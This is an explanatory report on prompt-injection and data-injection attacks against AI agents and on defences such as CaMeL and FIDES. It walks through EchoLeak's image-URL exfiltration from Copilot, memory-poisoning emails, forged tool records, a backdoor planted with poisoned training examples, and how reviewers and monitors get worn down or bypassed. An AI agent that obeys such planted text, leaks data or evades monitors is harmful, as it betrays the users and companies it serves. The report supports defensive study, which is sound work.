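| Warning repeated with every message | 12.5% | 58.3% |
| User's task restated after every page as the only trusted instruction | 12.5% | 50.0% |
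| Scanner that removes suspicious passages from every page | 4.2% | 58.3% |

With each of the three added wordings, the agent still took at least one step towards the attacker's goal in more than 90% of runs. The scanner did best, but in the file directory it removed the names and contents that the agent used to navigate, and all the attacks and all the users' tasks failed there.

A better scanner need not have such large drawbacks. Anthropic tested its browser agent against an automated attacker that adapted its approach and had 100 attempts in each environment. With Claude Opus 4.5, 8.0% of attacks succeeded against the model alone, 7.6% with the company's original safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones. Those safeguards include classifiers, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*, which also describes how Microsoft combines a scanner with a technique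 that marks untrusted text for the model. Anthropic's original safeguards barely reduced the success rate, so a product's safety can't be judged just by whether it has a scanner.

A behaviour monitor checks what the agent does rather than what it reads, so it doesn't have to recognise the trap. If the traveller asked for a price comparison and her agent starts typing her password into a form, the monitor can flag the typing even if the pop-up looked reasonable. Liu and colleagues mention a method that runs the agent a second time with the user's request masked. If the agent takes the same action anyway, the page probably prompted it.

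A monitor can only judge what shows up in behaviour, though, so it may miss an agent that reads a false clue and reports a false conclusion without doing anything unusual. A monitor that reviews an email after the agent has sent it can raise an alarm but can't recall it. Guo and colleagues tried defences in the task instructions, the agent's standing instructions and the supervision of its actions. They report that these reduced leaks without stopping them, but give no figures.

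### What the system cards report

Developers publish safety test results in system cards, documents that accompany a new model. Anthropic's cards show rapid improvement during 2026. In Gray Swan's general test, the attack success rate after 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Claude Opus 5, The Decoder reports. In a coding environment, an adaptive attacker succeeded against Opus 4.8 on 7.03% of single attempts without safeguards and 2.09% with them, according to VentureBeat.

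Opus 5 also had the 0% result in 129 browser scenarios. Anthropic had tested Opus 4.8 on 129 web environments that it kept out of training, and if these are the same ones, Opus 5 did not get its result by training on them. The true rate could still be above zero. If it were 2.3% and the scenarios were independent, an evaluator would see no successful attacks about one time in twenty.

TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 had low failure rates when attackers wrote to it directly, but higher ones when attacks came through tools and outside content, as most attacks on agents do. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) cautions that the absence of observed failures in its alignment results does not establish reliability in other settings. The same caution applies equally well to injection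 tests.

Both companies have released newer models since. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, and its system card has a section on prompt injection in agents (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*). The July figures for Opus 5 can't be used to judge how well Fable 5.2 or Claude Opus 5.5 resists these attacks, and they are even less useful for judging GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4, which come from other developers.

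### A low rate over many attempts

The success rate for a single attempt can understate the risk from repeated attempts. In an older Gray Swan test, strong attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on 4.7% of single attempts, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. If every attempt were independent and equally likely to succeed, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.953^10, or about 38%, after ten attempts and over 99% after 100.

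The measured rates were 33.6% after ten attempts and 63% after 100. The assumption therefore predicts the rate fairly well for ten attempts but poorly for 100, probably because the targets differ in difficulty, as they did in CAISI's repeated tests. Still, an attacker with 100 attempts succeeded more often than not against a model that resisted about 95% of first attempts.

It is even worse to assume that attempts succeed or fail independently when many agents read the same trap. If a thousand agents running the same model visit a page with the same planted text, they are likely to respond in similar ways, so the attacker has made closer to one attempt than a thousand. Most such pages will divert almost none of their visitors, but one that works could divert a large share.

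## How one email made Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security's Aim Labs found that an outsider could steal a company's internal information by emailing one of its employees. The attack, which became known as EchoLeak, worked through Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Outlook, Teams and other Office programs. In Franklin and colleagues' classification, the email was a data exfiltration trap.

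*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack from public material, mostly Aim Labs' own account. Reddy and Gujral did not reproduce the attack, and Microsoft's filters are proprietary, so their explanation of why each safeguard failed is partly inference.

### What Copilot could read and how the data left

When an employee asks Copilot a question, the software searches for relevant material and adds it to the model's prompt. The search covers what that employee is allowed to open, and TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* lists emails, OneDrive files, Teams chats and SharePoint documents. It also covered emails from strangers, so the attacker needed only an employee's address. The attacker's email could sit in the inbox until the employee asked a question that made Copilot retrieve it.

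While Copilot was answering, the email's text led the model to put the most sensitive details from its prompt into the web address of an image and include that image in its answer. The chat window loaded the image automatically, and the request for it carried the details to the attacker's server. Researchers call this a zero-click attack because the victim did not have to click anything. The attack still required the victim to use Copilot, and it could leak only material in the prompt for that answer.

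The attack got past several safeguards, each of which depended on an assumption.

| Stage | Safeguard or design choice | Assumption that failed |
|---|---|---|
| The email arrives | A classifier looks for prompt injections | An attack reads like an order to an AI. This one read like a business request to the employee. |
| Copilot gathers material | The search uses internal and outside sources together | A stranger's email can share a prompt with confidential files and do no harm |
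| Copilot writes its answer | A filter removes links to outside sites | The filter recognises every way of writing a link |
| The chat window shows the answer | The browser loads images only from approved domains | No approved domain fetches content from elsewhere. A Microsoft Teams service did. |
| The employee reads the answer | She can look for anything odd | Copilot mentions the email that shaped its answer. The email asked it not to. |

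The employee would have seen at most what looked like a broken image. Microsoft could repair the classifier, the link filter and the list of approved domains without changing what Copilot does. Copilot's mixing of sources is harder to change because it is much of the product's appeal. Aim Labs' researchers objected to this mixing, saying in a remark quoted by TechRepublic that an "underprivileged email" should not be able to relate to privileged data.

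### Microsoft's fix

Aim Labs reported the flaw privately, and Microsoft deployed a fix in May 2025. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711*, which reproduces Microsoft's record of the flaw, lists Copilot as a service that runs only on the provider's servers, so customers had nothing to install. Microsoft published its advisory on 11 June, the same day Aim Labs made the attack public. The advisory describes the flaw as "AI command injection" that could let an unauthorised attacker disclose information over a network. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists the flaw's severity as 9.3 out of 10. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025) reported that there was no evidence of malicious use.

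Microsoft's record classifies the flaw as a failure to neutralise special elements in text that one component passes to another. But an email can manipulate a language model with only ordinary words, so the changes that Reddy and Gujral describe are a partial fix. Copilot now strips some links and embedded images from outside content, and Microsoft reportedly added options to keep outside messages out of certain answers.

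Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of a prompt injection extracting data from an AI product in live use. The attack did work on the live product, but researchers carried it out. The image trick that got the data out was probably not new, since Willison describes it in *The Summer of Johann* as a classic "seen in dozens of previous systems".

### The three conditions for a leak

Such leaks are possible when an agent reads untrusted content, can access private data, and can send information out, a combination Willison named the "lethal trifecta". Copilot met all three conditions, and EchoLeak would have failed if any one had been missing. But each capability is also useful. For example, a purchasing employee's assistant needs all three to compare a supplier's new quote with last year's contract and send a reply.

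If the assistant ignores everything from outside the company, it can't read the quote. It may still read some outside text, because colleagues forward emails and save suppliers' attachments on the shared drive. Reddy and Gujral suggest a compromise in which the assistant uses internal sources by default, outside sources only on request, and never both in one answer. The employee could then get a summary of the quote or of the contract, but she would have to compare them herself. The paper is inconsistent about how well this works. Reddy and Gujral argue in the text that EchoLeak "fails by design" if strangers' emails never inform answers about internal projects, but in their table of defences they list a similar rule as failing to stop the automatic leak. The table is theoretical, and the argument in the text is more convincing because an email that never enters the prompt can't affect the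 answer.

Without access to private data, the assistant would have nothing to compare the quote with. A milder restriction is to give it only the files the task needs. A trap in the quote could then expose the contract's terms but not the salary records. However, the employee would have to find the contract herself, which is the sort of chore she wanted the assistant to do.

Blocking the assistant from sending data outside the company would remove the fewest useful functions here. The assistant could still read both documents and draft the reply, and the employee would press "send". It would lose web searches and any other tool that contacts an outside server. However, it is hard to be sure that every route out is blocked. Copilot could not send email on its own, and Microsoft had already restricted links and images, but data could still leak. Willison lists other routes, including any tool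 that can make a web request and any approved domain so broad that an attacker can rent space on it. Blocking every route would still not prevent harm inside the company, such as a false answer or a deleted file.

OpenAI had the same problem with ChatGPT. It had stopped the assistant from adding data to web addresses, according to eWeek's *A ‘Zombie’ AI Attack Shows How ChatGPT Can Leak Your Secrets*. Researchers at the security company Radware then got around this with ready-made addresses, one for each character, much like the letter-by-letter links in the demonstration against Claude. They reported the flaw in September 2025, and OpenAI patched it in mid-December.

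### The attacks of July 2026

Companies have fixed individual routes since EchoLeak, but researchers keep finding others. In May 2026 Microsoft published another advisory with the same title as EchoLeak's, *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), though the two flaws may have different causes. The Next Web's *Four teams just broke AI agents four ways in ten days* (2026) covers four pieces of research from July, which affect the three conditions in different ways.

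One test, described by The Next Web, targeted an agent's memory. Many personal agents keep notes between conversations, so they can act on an email days after reading it, when it is no longer in the prompt. Researchers emailed the agent's inbox from an account they controlled. The messages passed ordinary spam filters, and in more than half of cases the agent saved the researchers' instructions without warning the user.

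Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured this type of attack in *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*. They trained a small language model to write the emails, using a copy of a typical agent for practice and never the target itself. An attack counted as a success only if the agent saved a false memory, gave no sign of it in its reply and acted on it in a later session. Across 56 test cases, a single email succeeded against OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, running on GPT-5.4 87.5% of the time when the agent checked the inbox on a schedule and 75.0% when the user asked it to check. For an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rates were 71.4% for scheduled checks and 48.2% for requested ones. The tests began with the email already in the inbox, so they did not cover spam filters.

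When the user also asked OpenClaw to report what it had checked and done, the attack's success rate fell from 75.0% to 1.8%. But the agent still saved the false memory in 67.9% of cases, so the request mostly exposed the attack instead of preventing it. The user would still have had to find the memory and delete it.

The second piece of research, by Manifold Security, concerned Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant. The attack comes from another browser extension that can run code on Claude's website. According to The Hacker News (2026), such an extension can fake a user's click to start any of nine built-in tasks, three of which read the user's Gmail, latest Google Doc or calendar. By default the user must still approve the task, but in "Act without asking" mode it runs immediately. The assistant is a confused deputy because of a fault in its own code, not because a web page misled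 it, so the fault is the same whichever Claude model the user selects. Manifold showed that the assistant accepts a fake click, but getting the data to an attacker would take a further step.

Manifold reported the flaw on 21 May. Anthropic closed the report because an earlier one already covered the underlying problem, which it described as open "pending a complete fix". The Hacker News unpacked the version current in mid-July and found that it still had the flaw.

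An attacker who has tampered with the model doesn't need to feed it outside text. Katie Paxton-Fear and two colleagues at the security company Semgrep gave a freely downloadable model ten poisoned training examples, after which it wrote code with a hidden security hole. This took about an hour and cost less than £75. The Next Web also reports that David Kaplan, of the security company Origin, built a model that secretly sends data out through an email tool. An office assistant running on that model could leak files without reading a stranger's email, so filtering its inbox would not stop the leak.

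The fourth study shows how an assistant can come to meet one of the three conditions after someone has approved it. PromptArmor, another security company, tracked 2,517 connectors, which link ChatGPT and Claude to services such as Gmail and Slack. In six weeks 931 of them changed, and suppliers added 1,686 tools to connectors already in use. Dropbox's connector went from eight tools to 24. Four of the new tools can destroy data, which none of the original eight could do. A company that finds no way for data to leave through a connector can't assume that this is still true a month later.

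The Next Web argues that in all four cases the model works properly and something around it fails. That describes the fake click and the changing connectors well, but not the poisoned model, which is itself the faulty part. It is also doubtful for the memory case, because a model selected what to save.

### Forged data instead of orders

EchoLeak's email contained a disguised request to Copilot. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, July 2026) describes an attack that forges information the agent has good reason to trust, so it doesn't need to include a request.

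A tool that fetches email returns each message as a record with labelled fields. The email service fills in some fields, such as the sender's address, and the sender writes others, such as the body. An attacker can write a body that imitates the start of a second record with a different sender. Ordinary software would still treat it as body text because it follows exact rules about where a field ends, but a language model relies on how the text looks, so even a rough imitation can mislead it.

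Choi and colleagues formally distinguish data injection from ordinary prompt injection. Let *I* be the instructions, *T* the trusted data that the tool supplies, and *U* the untrusted data, to which the attacker adds text *A*. The model responds almost as if *A* were part of *I* after an ordinary prompt injection, and almost as if *A* were part of *T* after a data injection. For example, suppose the purchasing employee asks which bank account the finance director wants her to use. The assistant does what she asked, but it relies on a forged email that appears to be from the director, so it gives her the attacker's account number.

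The researchers demonstrated the attack on products from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google and on the open-source Nanobrowser.

| Forged information | What the agent did | Affected products |
|---|---|---|
| The identifier of a button on a web page | Pressed "Buy Now" while summarising reviews | Claude in Chrome, Antigravity, Nanobrowser |
| The author of a comment on a software project | Ran the attacker's command as a maintainer's advice | Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI |
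| The record of an earlier tool call | Merged code that it had not read | Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI |
| The sender of an email | Named the wrong sender | ChatGPT, Claude |
| The author of a Slack message | Attributed it to the channel's administrator | Claude Code |

The coding agents asked for approval before running a command, but the forgery affected the request too. Claude Code's prompt described the attacker's software package as one the maintainer had suggested. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google acknowledged the reports, but Nanobrowser had not replied.

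The button attack failed against OpenAI's browser, ChatGPT Atlas, because Atlas gives page elements random identifiers that an attacker can't predict. But this doesn't stop other attacks. Notebookcheck (2026) reports that in August the security company Zenity Labs showed that attackers could take over Atlas and four other AI browsers through ordinary emails, invitations and web pages.

### Why looking for instructions is not enough

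Choi and colleagues tested defences on an agent running on GPT-5.2, using 96 tasks involving email, Slack, banking and travel. They used 935 existing attacks that give the agent orders and 108 new ones that forge data. With no added defence, the attacks that give orders succeeded 0.2% of the time, while those that forge data succeeded 49.1% of the time.

A content scanner flagged 326 of the 935 orders but none of the 108 forgeries, because the forgeries contain no commands to detect. A behaviour monitor, which compared the agent's actions with the user's request, allowed 94 of the forgeries because the user wanted to pay the supplier and only the account number was wrong. It referred the other 14 to a person but gave the right reason for only one, so a reviewer would usually have been looking for the wrong problem.

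The 0.2% doesn't mean that developers have solved the older problem. Those 935 attacks come from a public benchmark, and testing against a fixed set of attacks can make a model look safer than it is. CAISI found that new attacks succeeded far more often than old ones. Similarly, Zhang and colleagues found that simple handwritten instructions to save a false memory never succeeded against GPT-5.4, while emails from their trained model usually did.

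Defences that limit what the agent can do with data, or make the data's labels harder to forge, did better against forged data.

| Defence | Forged-data attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | 86.5% |
| Random labels on data fields | 28.7% | 83.3% |
| Rules on which actions the agent may take (Progent) | 22.2% | 81.4% |
| Strict tracking of data by origin (CaMeL) | 0% | 36.5% |

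Random labels failed mainly when the agent processed a whole list. If the user asked for the total of her transactions, the agent included the fake one even though its label was wrong. Only strict tracking stopped every forgery, but the agent then completed fewer than half as many ordinary tasks as it did with no defence.

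## CaMeL and permissions enforced outside the model

The strict tracking that stopped every forged-data attack in Choi and colleagues' tests comes from CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025 in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. Its designers assume that a model may obey any text it reads, including injections, so they limit what the agent can do when that happens. The name stands for "capabilities for machine learning", where a capability is a label on a piece of data that determines how the agent may use it.

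### Two models and an interpreter

An ordinary agent uses the same model to decide what to do and to read what strangers have written. CaMeL uses separate models for these jobs, an arrangement Willison proposed in 2023. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works.

The planning model receives the user's request and a description of the tools, then writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program sets out the tool calls, their order and the results that each one uses. The model finishes the program before the agent opens any email, file or web page, so a stranger's text can't affect the plan.

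The quarantined model reads the untrusted text but has no tools. The program uses it like a function, for example to find an email address in a long message and return it in a fixed format.

The interpreter is conventional software that runs the program and makes the tool calls. It labels every value with where the value came from and who may read it. A value made from other values inherits their restrictions, so a summary of two files can go only to people who may read both. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a small function that examines the tool, the arguments and their labels, and returns "allow" or "deny" with a reason.

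### One request with and without an injection

Suppose an employee asks her agent to send the budget to Bob, whose address is in the notes of Monday's meeting. The planning model writes a program with four steps:

1. Open the notes.
2. Have the quarantined model find Bob's email address in them.
3. Fetch the budget.
4. Send the budget to that address.

A supplier who attended the meeting can edit the notes, so the interpreter marks both the notes and the address taken from them as untrusted. The budget's label lists Bob and the finance team as permitted readers. The company's policy allows an email to be sent only if every recipient may read everything in it.

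| What the notes contain | Address found in step 2 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's real address | Bob's | The agent sends him the budget |
| Bob's real address and an order to forward the employee's inbox | Bob's | The agent sends him the budget and forwards nothing |
| An outsider's address, given as Bob's | The outsider's | The interpreter blocks the email |
| A finance colleague's address, given as Bob's | The colleague's | The agent sends the budget to the wrong person |

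The order to forward the inbox could hijack an ordinary agent. In CaMeL, the quarantined model might try to follow the order, but that model has no tools, and no step in the program accesses the inbox.

The outsider's address is a harder case because the program runs as planned but with a wrong value in it. Separating the two models doesn't prevent this, so the budget would leak without the policy. The policy doesn't block the colleague's address, because she is allowed to read the budget.

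A stricter policy would catch that too. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of a rule against sending direct messages to untrusted recipients. Applied to this email, the rule would also block the legitimate request, because Bob's real address came from the same notes. The interpreter tracks where an address came from but can't check whether it is the right one.

### What the design guarantees

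*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) defines the guarantee in two parts. The first is control-flow integrity, which means the agent makes only the tool calls set out in a plan, and the plan depends only on the user's request and other trusted information, such as tool descriptions. The second is that the interpreter enforces the chosen policies on every call. Neither part depends on the model recognising an attack, so a more persuasive injection is no more likely to add a step to the plan.

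Untrusted text can still decide which branch of a plan the agent follows. For example, the employee might ask the agent to cancel Friday's room booking if the notes list the meeting as cancelled. Anyone who can edit the notes can then make the agent cancel the booking. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this branch steering. They don't count it as a violation, because the cancellation was already in the plan.

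The guarantee also requires that the user, the planning model and the tools be trustworthy, as Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) state in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*. It therefore doesn't cover a malicious tool description, hostile text that the user pastes into the request, or a planning model that misunderstands the request. Someone must also label the data correctly and write policies that forbid the right things.

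Finally, CaMeL's protection depends on its interpreter working correctly. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) models CaMeL's design mathematically and includes an email attack that fails against it. But Peters-Gill and colleagues report that the paper also identifies two weaknesses in CaMeL's software. When a program changes a variable only if an untrusted condition holds, the interpreter can keep labelling the variable as trusted even though its value depends on that condition. And when CaMeL retries a program that a policy has stopped, the pattern of failures can leak information.

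All of this applies to a single agent. When Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three CaMeL agents, text that one agent had treated as untrusted reached another agent as part of its user's instructions, and the second agent obeyed it.

### CaMeL's results on AgentDojo

Most tests of CaMeL use AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks in simulated office, Slack, banking and travel software. The benchmark plants attackers' instructions in the data that the tools return. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) cites Debenedetti and colleagues' report that CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with provable security, compared with 84% for an undefended agent.

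Later results support the security claim, but CaMeL completes far fewer tasks in many of them. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) lists earlier results for two models. *SecureClaw* (2026) adapted the released software to run on the whole benchmark. *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) tested four newer models (Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4) on the Slack tasks only.

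| Source | Set-up | Successful attacks | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* | o4-mini-high | 1 of 963 | 63% to 81%, depending on the software |
| *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 of 963 | 1% to 54%, depending on the software |
| *SecureClaw* | Adapted full run | 0 of 629 | 29 of 97 |
| Zhou and colleagues | Four newer models, no policies | 0 of 105 for each | 13 to 17 of 21 |
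| Zhou and colleagues | The same models with policies | 0 of 105 for each | 4 to 6 of 21 |

Part of the variation comes from the models. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 1.4% of the travel tasks, while o4-mini-high completed 74.3%. Zhou and colleagues isolated the effect of the policies by running the same models on the same tasks with and without them. Each model completed roughly two-thirds fewer tasks with the policies on.

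The policies made no visible difference to security in that test because the models resisted every attack even without them. These attacks were again a fixed public set, so Zhou and colleagues also ran a harsher test on their own system, ELBA, which checks every program an agent writes against the policies before or while the program runs. They replaced the prompts of some sub-agents with the attacker's text, so that these sub-agents worked for the attacker from the start. Between 16% and 42% of the injections succeeded without policies, depending on the model, and none of the 735 succeeded with them.

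ELBA's main policy is much like the rule David C passes on, that a model that reads a party's text drops to that party's privileges. ELBA completed 8 to 10 of the 21 Slack tasks, more than CaMeL with policies on, because its agents can look at some data and then write another program, but it took about three times as long. Zhou and colleagues did not run the harsher test on CaMeL.

In October 2026, Peters-Gill and colleagues reported results for models including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. They divided the AgentDojo tasks among several agents and ran CaMeL without policies in each agent. The average attack success rate across five models fell from 12.9% to 0.2%. Most of the improvement came from older models, such as GPT-4.1, whose rate fell from 36.1% to 0.5%. Fable 5's rate fell from 1.5% to zero. GPT-5.5 had resisted every attack without CaMeL, though the researchers caution that stronger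 attacks might still succeed against it.

### How FIDES differs

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents Microsoft's FIDES, which uses similar labels but does not fix the whole plan in advance. Its planning model works in the usual loop and receives the result of each tool call, but the software replaces untrusted parts with variable names. The model can pass a variable to a tool or to a quarantined model without seeing its contents.

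The model can also open a variable. From then on, the software treats the model's decisions as untrusted and blocks calls that need a trusted decision, such as bank transfers. FIDES's two basic policies are that consequential actions must come from trusted data and that information may go only to people allowed to read it.

This lets FIDES attempt some tasks whose next step depends on what the agent finds. Suppose the user wants a calendar entry if any of her last three emails asks for a meeting. The quarantined model can read the emails and return only "yes" or "no". An attacker can still force the wrong answer but can't fit new instructions into a yes or no, so a policy can reasonably let the planning model act on the answer. A second query then extracts the date and the names for the calendar entry.

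Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The table shows the percentage of ordinary tasks completed when there was no attack.

| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no policies | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with policies | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with policies | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

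Hiding untrusted text let the agent complete some tasks that the policies had blocked, though not the travel tasks, where GPT-4o struggled to use the variables. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES's travel result rose to 68%.

Attacks succeeded 152 times against the ordinary agent without policies, 21 times against FIDES without policies and never against FIDES with policies. AgentDojo's scorer recorded three successes in the last case, but the researchers excluded them after reading the logs. Across the whole test, they excluded cases such as messages that the policies permitted and attacks that changed only the wording of a text. The zero therefore means that no attack broke a policy, though a user might still object to some of what the attacks did.

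FIDES also has gaps that its designers acknowledge. It blocks direct copying of secret data, but someone who can see the sequence of tools the agent calls may be able to infer part of a secret. By default, it checks only tool calls and treats the answer shown to the user as harmless. The EchoLeak attack leaked data through an image in such an answer, so a chat assistant would also need a check on its answers.

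Companies can already build on this design. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced on 20 May that FIDES was available in its Agent Framework, a toolkit for developers. Microsoft has also described prototypes for its coding assistant, GitHub Copilot CLI. In one example, an attacker posts a request in a public code project asking the agent to copy information from a private project into a public comment. A policy limiting who can read the private information would block that comment, whatever reason the attacker gave.

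### Treating the model as an untrusted component

A November 2026 study by Aljumaily and colleagues examines what an attacker can still do once fixed rules are in place. They built 13 tasks and 12 tools, including tools that send email, change a configuration or adjust industrial equipment. They scored each unauthorised action for severity from 0 to 10. Writing a file scored 3, sending an email 5, changing an equipment setting 9 and sending out confidential data 10.

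The table gives results for the worst case, a simulated model that always obeys the attacker and tries every attack in a library. An action is severe if it scored 8 or more, and harm is the worst score in each episode, averaged over all episodes.

| Defence | Episodes with an unauthorised action | Episodes with a severe action | Average harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 10.00 |
| Marked untrusted text and an attack detector | 100% | 100% | 10.00 |
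| List of permitted tools | 92% | 62% | 7.08 |
| Thorough checks on each call's arguments | 62% | 8% | 2.92 |
| Permissions limited to the task, with a rule on confidential data | 23.1% | 0% | 0.69 |

The last set of rules stopped all data theft, unauthorised changes and tampering with equipment. The attacks that still worked put bad content into permitted actions, such as a false statement in a report the agent was supposed to write or a phishing link in an email it was supposed to send.

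The harm score of 0.69 may understate this remainder. Three failures in the 13 tasks would give this score if each scored 3, the score for writing a file. The researchers score the tool used and ignore the content, so a false report that a pressure reading is normal counts the same as a false lunch menu. They advise operators who consider false content more serious to send it for review at a lower threshold.

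Aljumaily and colleagues acknowledge that the strictest rules succeed partly by design, because the permissions match the list that the scoring program uses to decide what is authorised. No real company has such a list. The study is better evidence about which attacks get past good rules than about how often good rules succeed.

The researchers also ran the tasks with two small open models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B. Under the strictest rules, the models attempted the attacker's action in 64% and 84% of episodes but achieved the attacker's goal in only 1.3% and 7.7%. All the successes came from one task, in which the agent wrote a report on a pressure reading. With the larger model, marked text and a detector stopped every attack without fixed rules and without impairing ordinary tasks, but the researchers used a fixed set of attacks and did not try to adapt them to the detector.

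### Why more argument checks don't help

An argument check compares a tool call with what the task permits. For the pressure report, it can confirm that the agent is using the right tool, writing to the right file and keeping to the right length. A false report can pass all of these checks because it differs from a true one only in its description of the equipment, so any rule about tool, file or length that blocked the false report would also block the true one.

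To tell them apart, the checker would need the actual pressure. If it could get the reading from a trusted sensor, the software could copy the number straight into the report, and the model would have no chance to change it. This wouldn't work for most of what people ask agents to write, such as a summary of a week's emails, because no database holds the correct version.

A second model could judge whether the summary is fair, but it would have to read the same emails. An attacker could try to mislead it too, so the result would again depend on a model resisting an attack. Costa and colleagues make the same point about FIDES, where an email could instruct the quarantined model to return an empty summary. They suggest requiring that message content also come from trusted sources, but then the agent could no longer summarise emails from strangers.

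Aljumaily and colleagues would send such content to a person, but they tested this only in simulation. No person took part. Their simulated reviewer catches a harmful request with probability

*h* = 0.9 × max(0.3, 1 − 0.3*L*) × 0.93^*k*

where *L* is the average number of harmless requests per task and *k* counts earlier attempts and requests. With 0.57 harmless requests per task, the reviewer catches 75% of harmful requests at first and 36% after ten earlier ones.

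Under these assumptions, adding a reviewer to the strictest rules cut the share of episodes with an unauthorised action from 23.1% to 8.7%, and the average harm from 0.69 to 0.26. A reviewer without fixed rules failed completely, because the simulated attacker could keep asking. Even a reviewer who never tired let a severe action through in 92.6% of episodes. These figures illustrate how repeated requests get past a defence that fails occasionally, but they don't measure how people behave.

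### Who writes the policies

Fixed enforcement works only as well as the policies someone has to write for it. In Aljumaily and colleagues' simulation, average harm rose from 0.69 to 1.62 when each rule had a 20% chance of being missing, and to 3.21 at 40%. Peters-Gill and colleagues left policies out of their tests partly because they would have had to choose arbitrarily among many possible policies.

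*NOMOS* (2026) describes a system that turns a company's written policies into automatic checks on tool calls. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, it reduced the success rate of attacks on one model from 46.5% to zero. But the benchmark's score did not capture all the harm. Injected instructions still diverted payments to payees the customer already knew. In a travel task, an agent emailed the user's passport and card numbers to an address the user had named in her request. The software allowed this because the written policy was incomplete and did not forbid it.

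Writing policies may take less work than these cases suggest, since a company can write one for each tool and reuse it for every task. Kolluri and colleagues argue that FIDES's two basic policies are enough for most practical situations. But general policies also block some honest requests, such as sending the budget to an address in the notes, and each exception takes more work and creates another chance of a mistake.

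Each CaMeL policy is also limited to checking a single tool call as it happens. In an example from Nikolaou and colleagues, a security team requires approval before anyone disconnects a computer from the network. If the plan leaves out the approval, CaMeL finds the problem only when it reaches the disconnection, perhaps after a long investigation. The researchers' extension to CaMeL checks the whole plan before it starts and shows the planning model how the plan would break the rule, so the model can add the missing step. The extension can also enforce rules about the entire task, such as closing every incident ticket before finishing.

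### Tasks that depend on what the agent finds

Some tasks can't be planned from the request alone. Costa and colleagues classified the AgentDojo tasks by whether the right tool calls depend on data the agent hasn't read yet. They did in 5% of the office tasks, 10% of the travel tasks, and about 43% of the Slack tasks and 44% of the banking tasks.

Many of the banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. FIDES blocks most of these, which Costa and colleagues regard as correct behaviour. If the user tells the agent to do whatever a file says, and a stranger can write to the file, the software can't separate the instructions the user wanted from the ones she didn't. A defence that completed all of these tasks would also have to carry out some attacks. Part of the loss of tasks therefore follows from the guarantee itself, and better engineering couldn't remove it.

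Peters-Gill and colleagues found that most of the other, more routine failures happened because a tool's result showed that another action was needed, but the plan had no branch for it. In some cases, a sub-agent couldn't find data for the requested machine or dates, so it returned data for similar ones, and the program continued without detecting the substitution. An ordinary agent might have read the result and tried again.

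Better models lose less performance under CaMeL because they anticipate more of what could happen. On AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL without policies lowered task completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Developers also had to describe the format of every tool's output in advance, since the planning model must write code to handle results it hasn't seen.

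### Questions passed back to the user

When a policy blocks a call the user wants, the agent can stop or ask her. If it asks often, approval fatigue can weaken the defence.

Kolluri and colleagues argue that systems like FIDES should be compared with existing products, many of which ask for approval before every consequential action. They counted the approvals that several agents needed for the AgentDojo tasks each agent completed. With o3-mini, an agent that asked before every consequential action needed an average of 48.2 approvals per run of the benchmark, while FIDES needed 18.8. FIDES completed 50.1% of the tasks without asking for approval, compared with 24.3% for the other agent. By this measure, fixed policies reduce the number of approvals, because the software asks only when a call fails a check.

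Prudentia, an agent that Kolluri and colleagues built on FIDES, reduces the number of approvals further by telling the planning model about the policies so it can plan around them. With o3-mini, it completed 59.1% of the tasks without asking for approval. With o4-mini, it needed 19.2 approvals, compared with 36.8 for FIDES, but completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2% compared with 75.7%).

Prudentia can also ask the user to approve data instead of actions. If an email lists ten jobs, the user can declare the email trustworthy once, and the agent then does all ten without asking again. This saves nine questions, but if the user overlooks an injection in the email, that one approval also authorises every action that follows from it. Approving each action separately would give the user another chance to notice at each harmful step.

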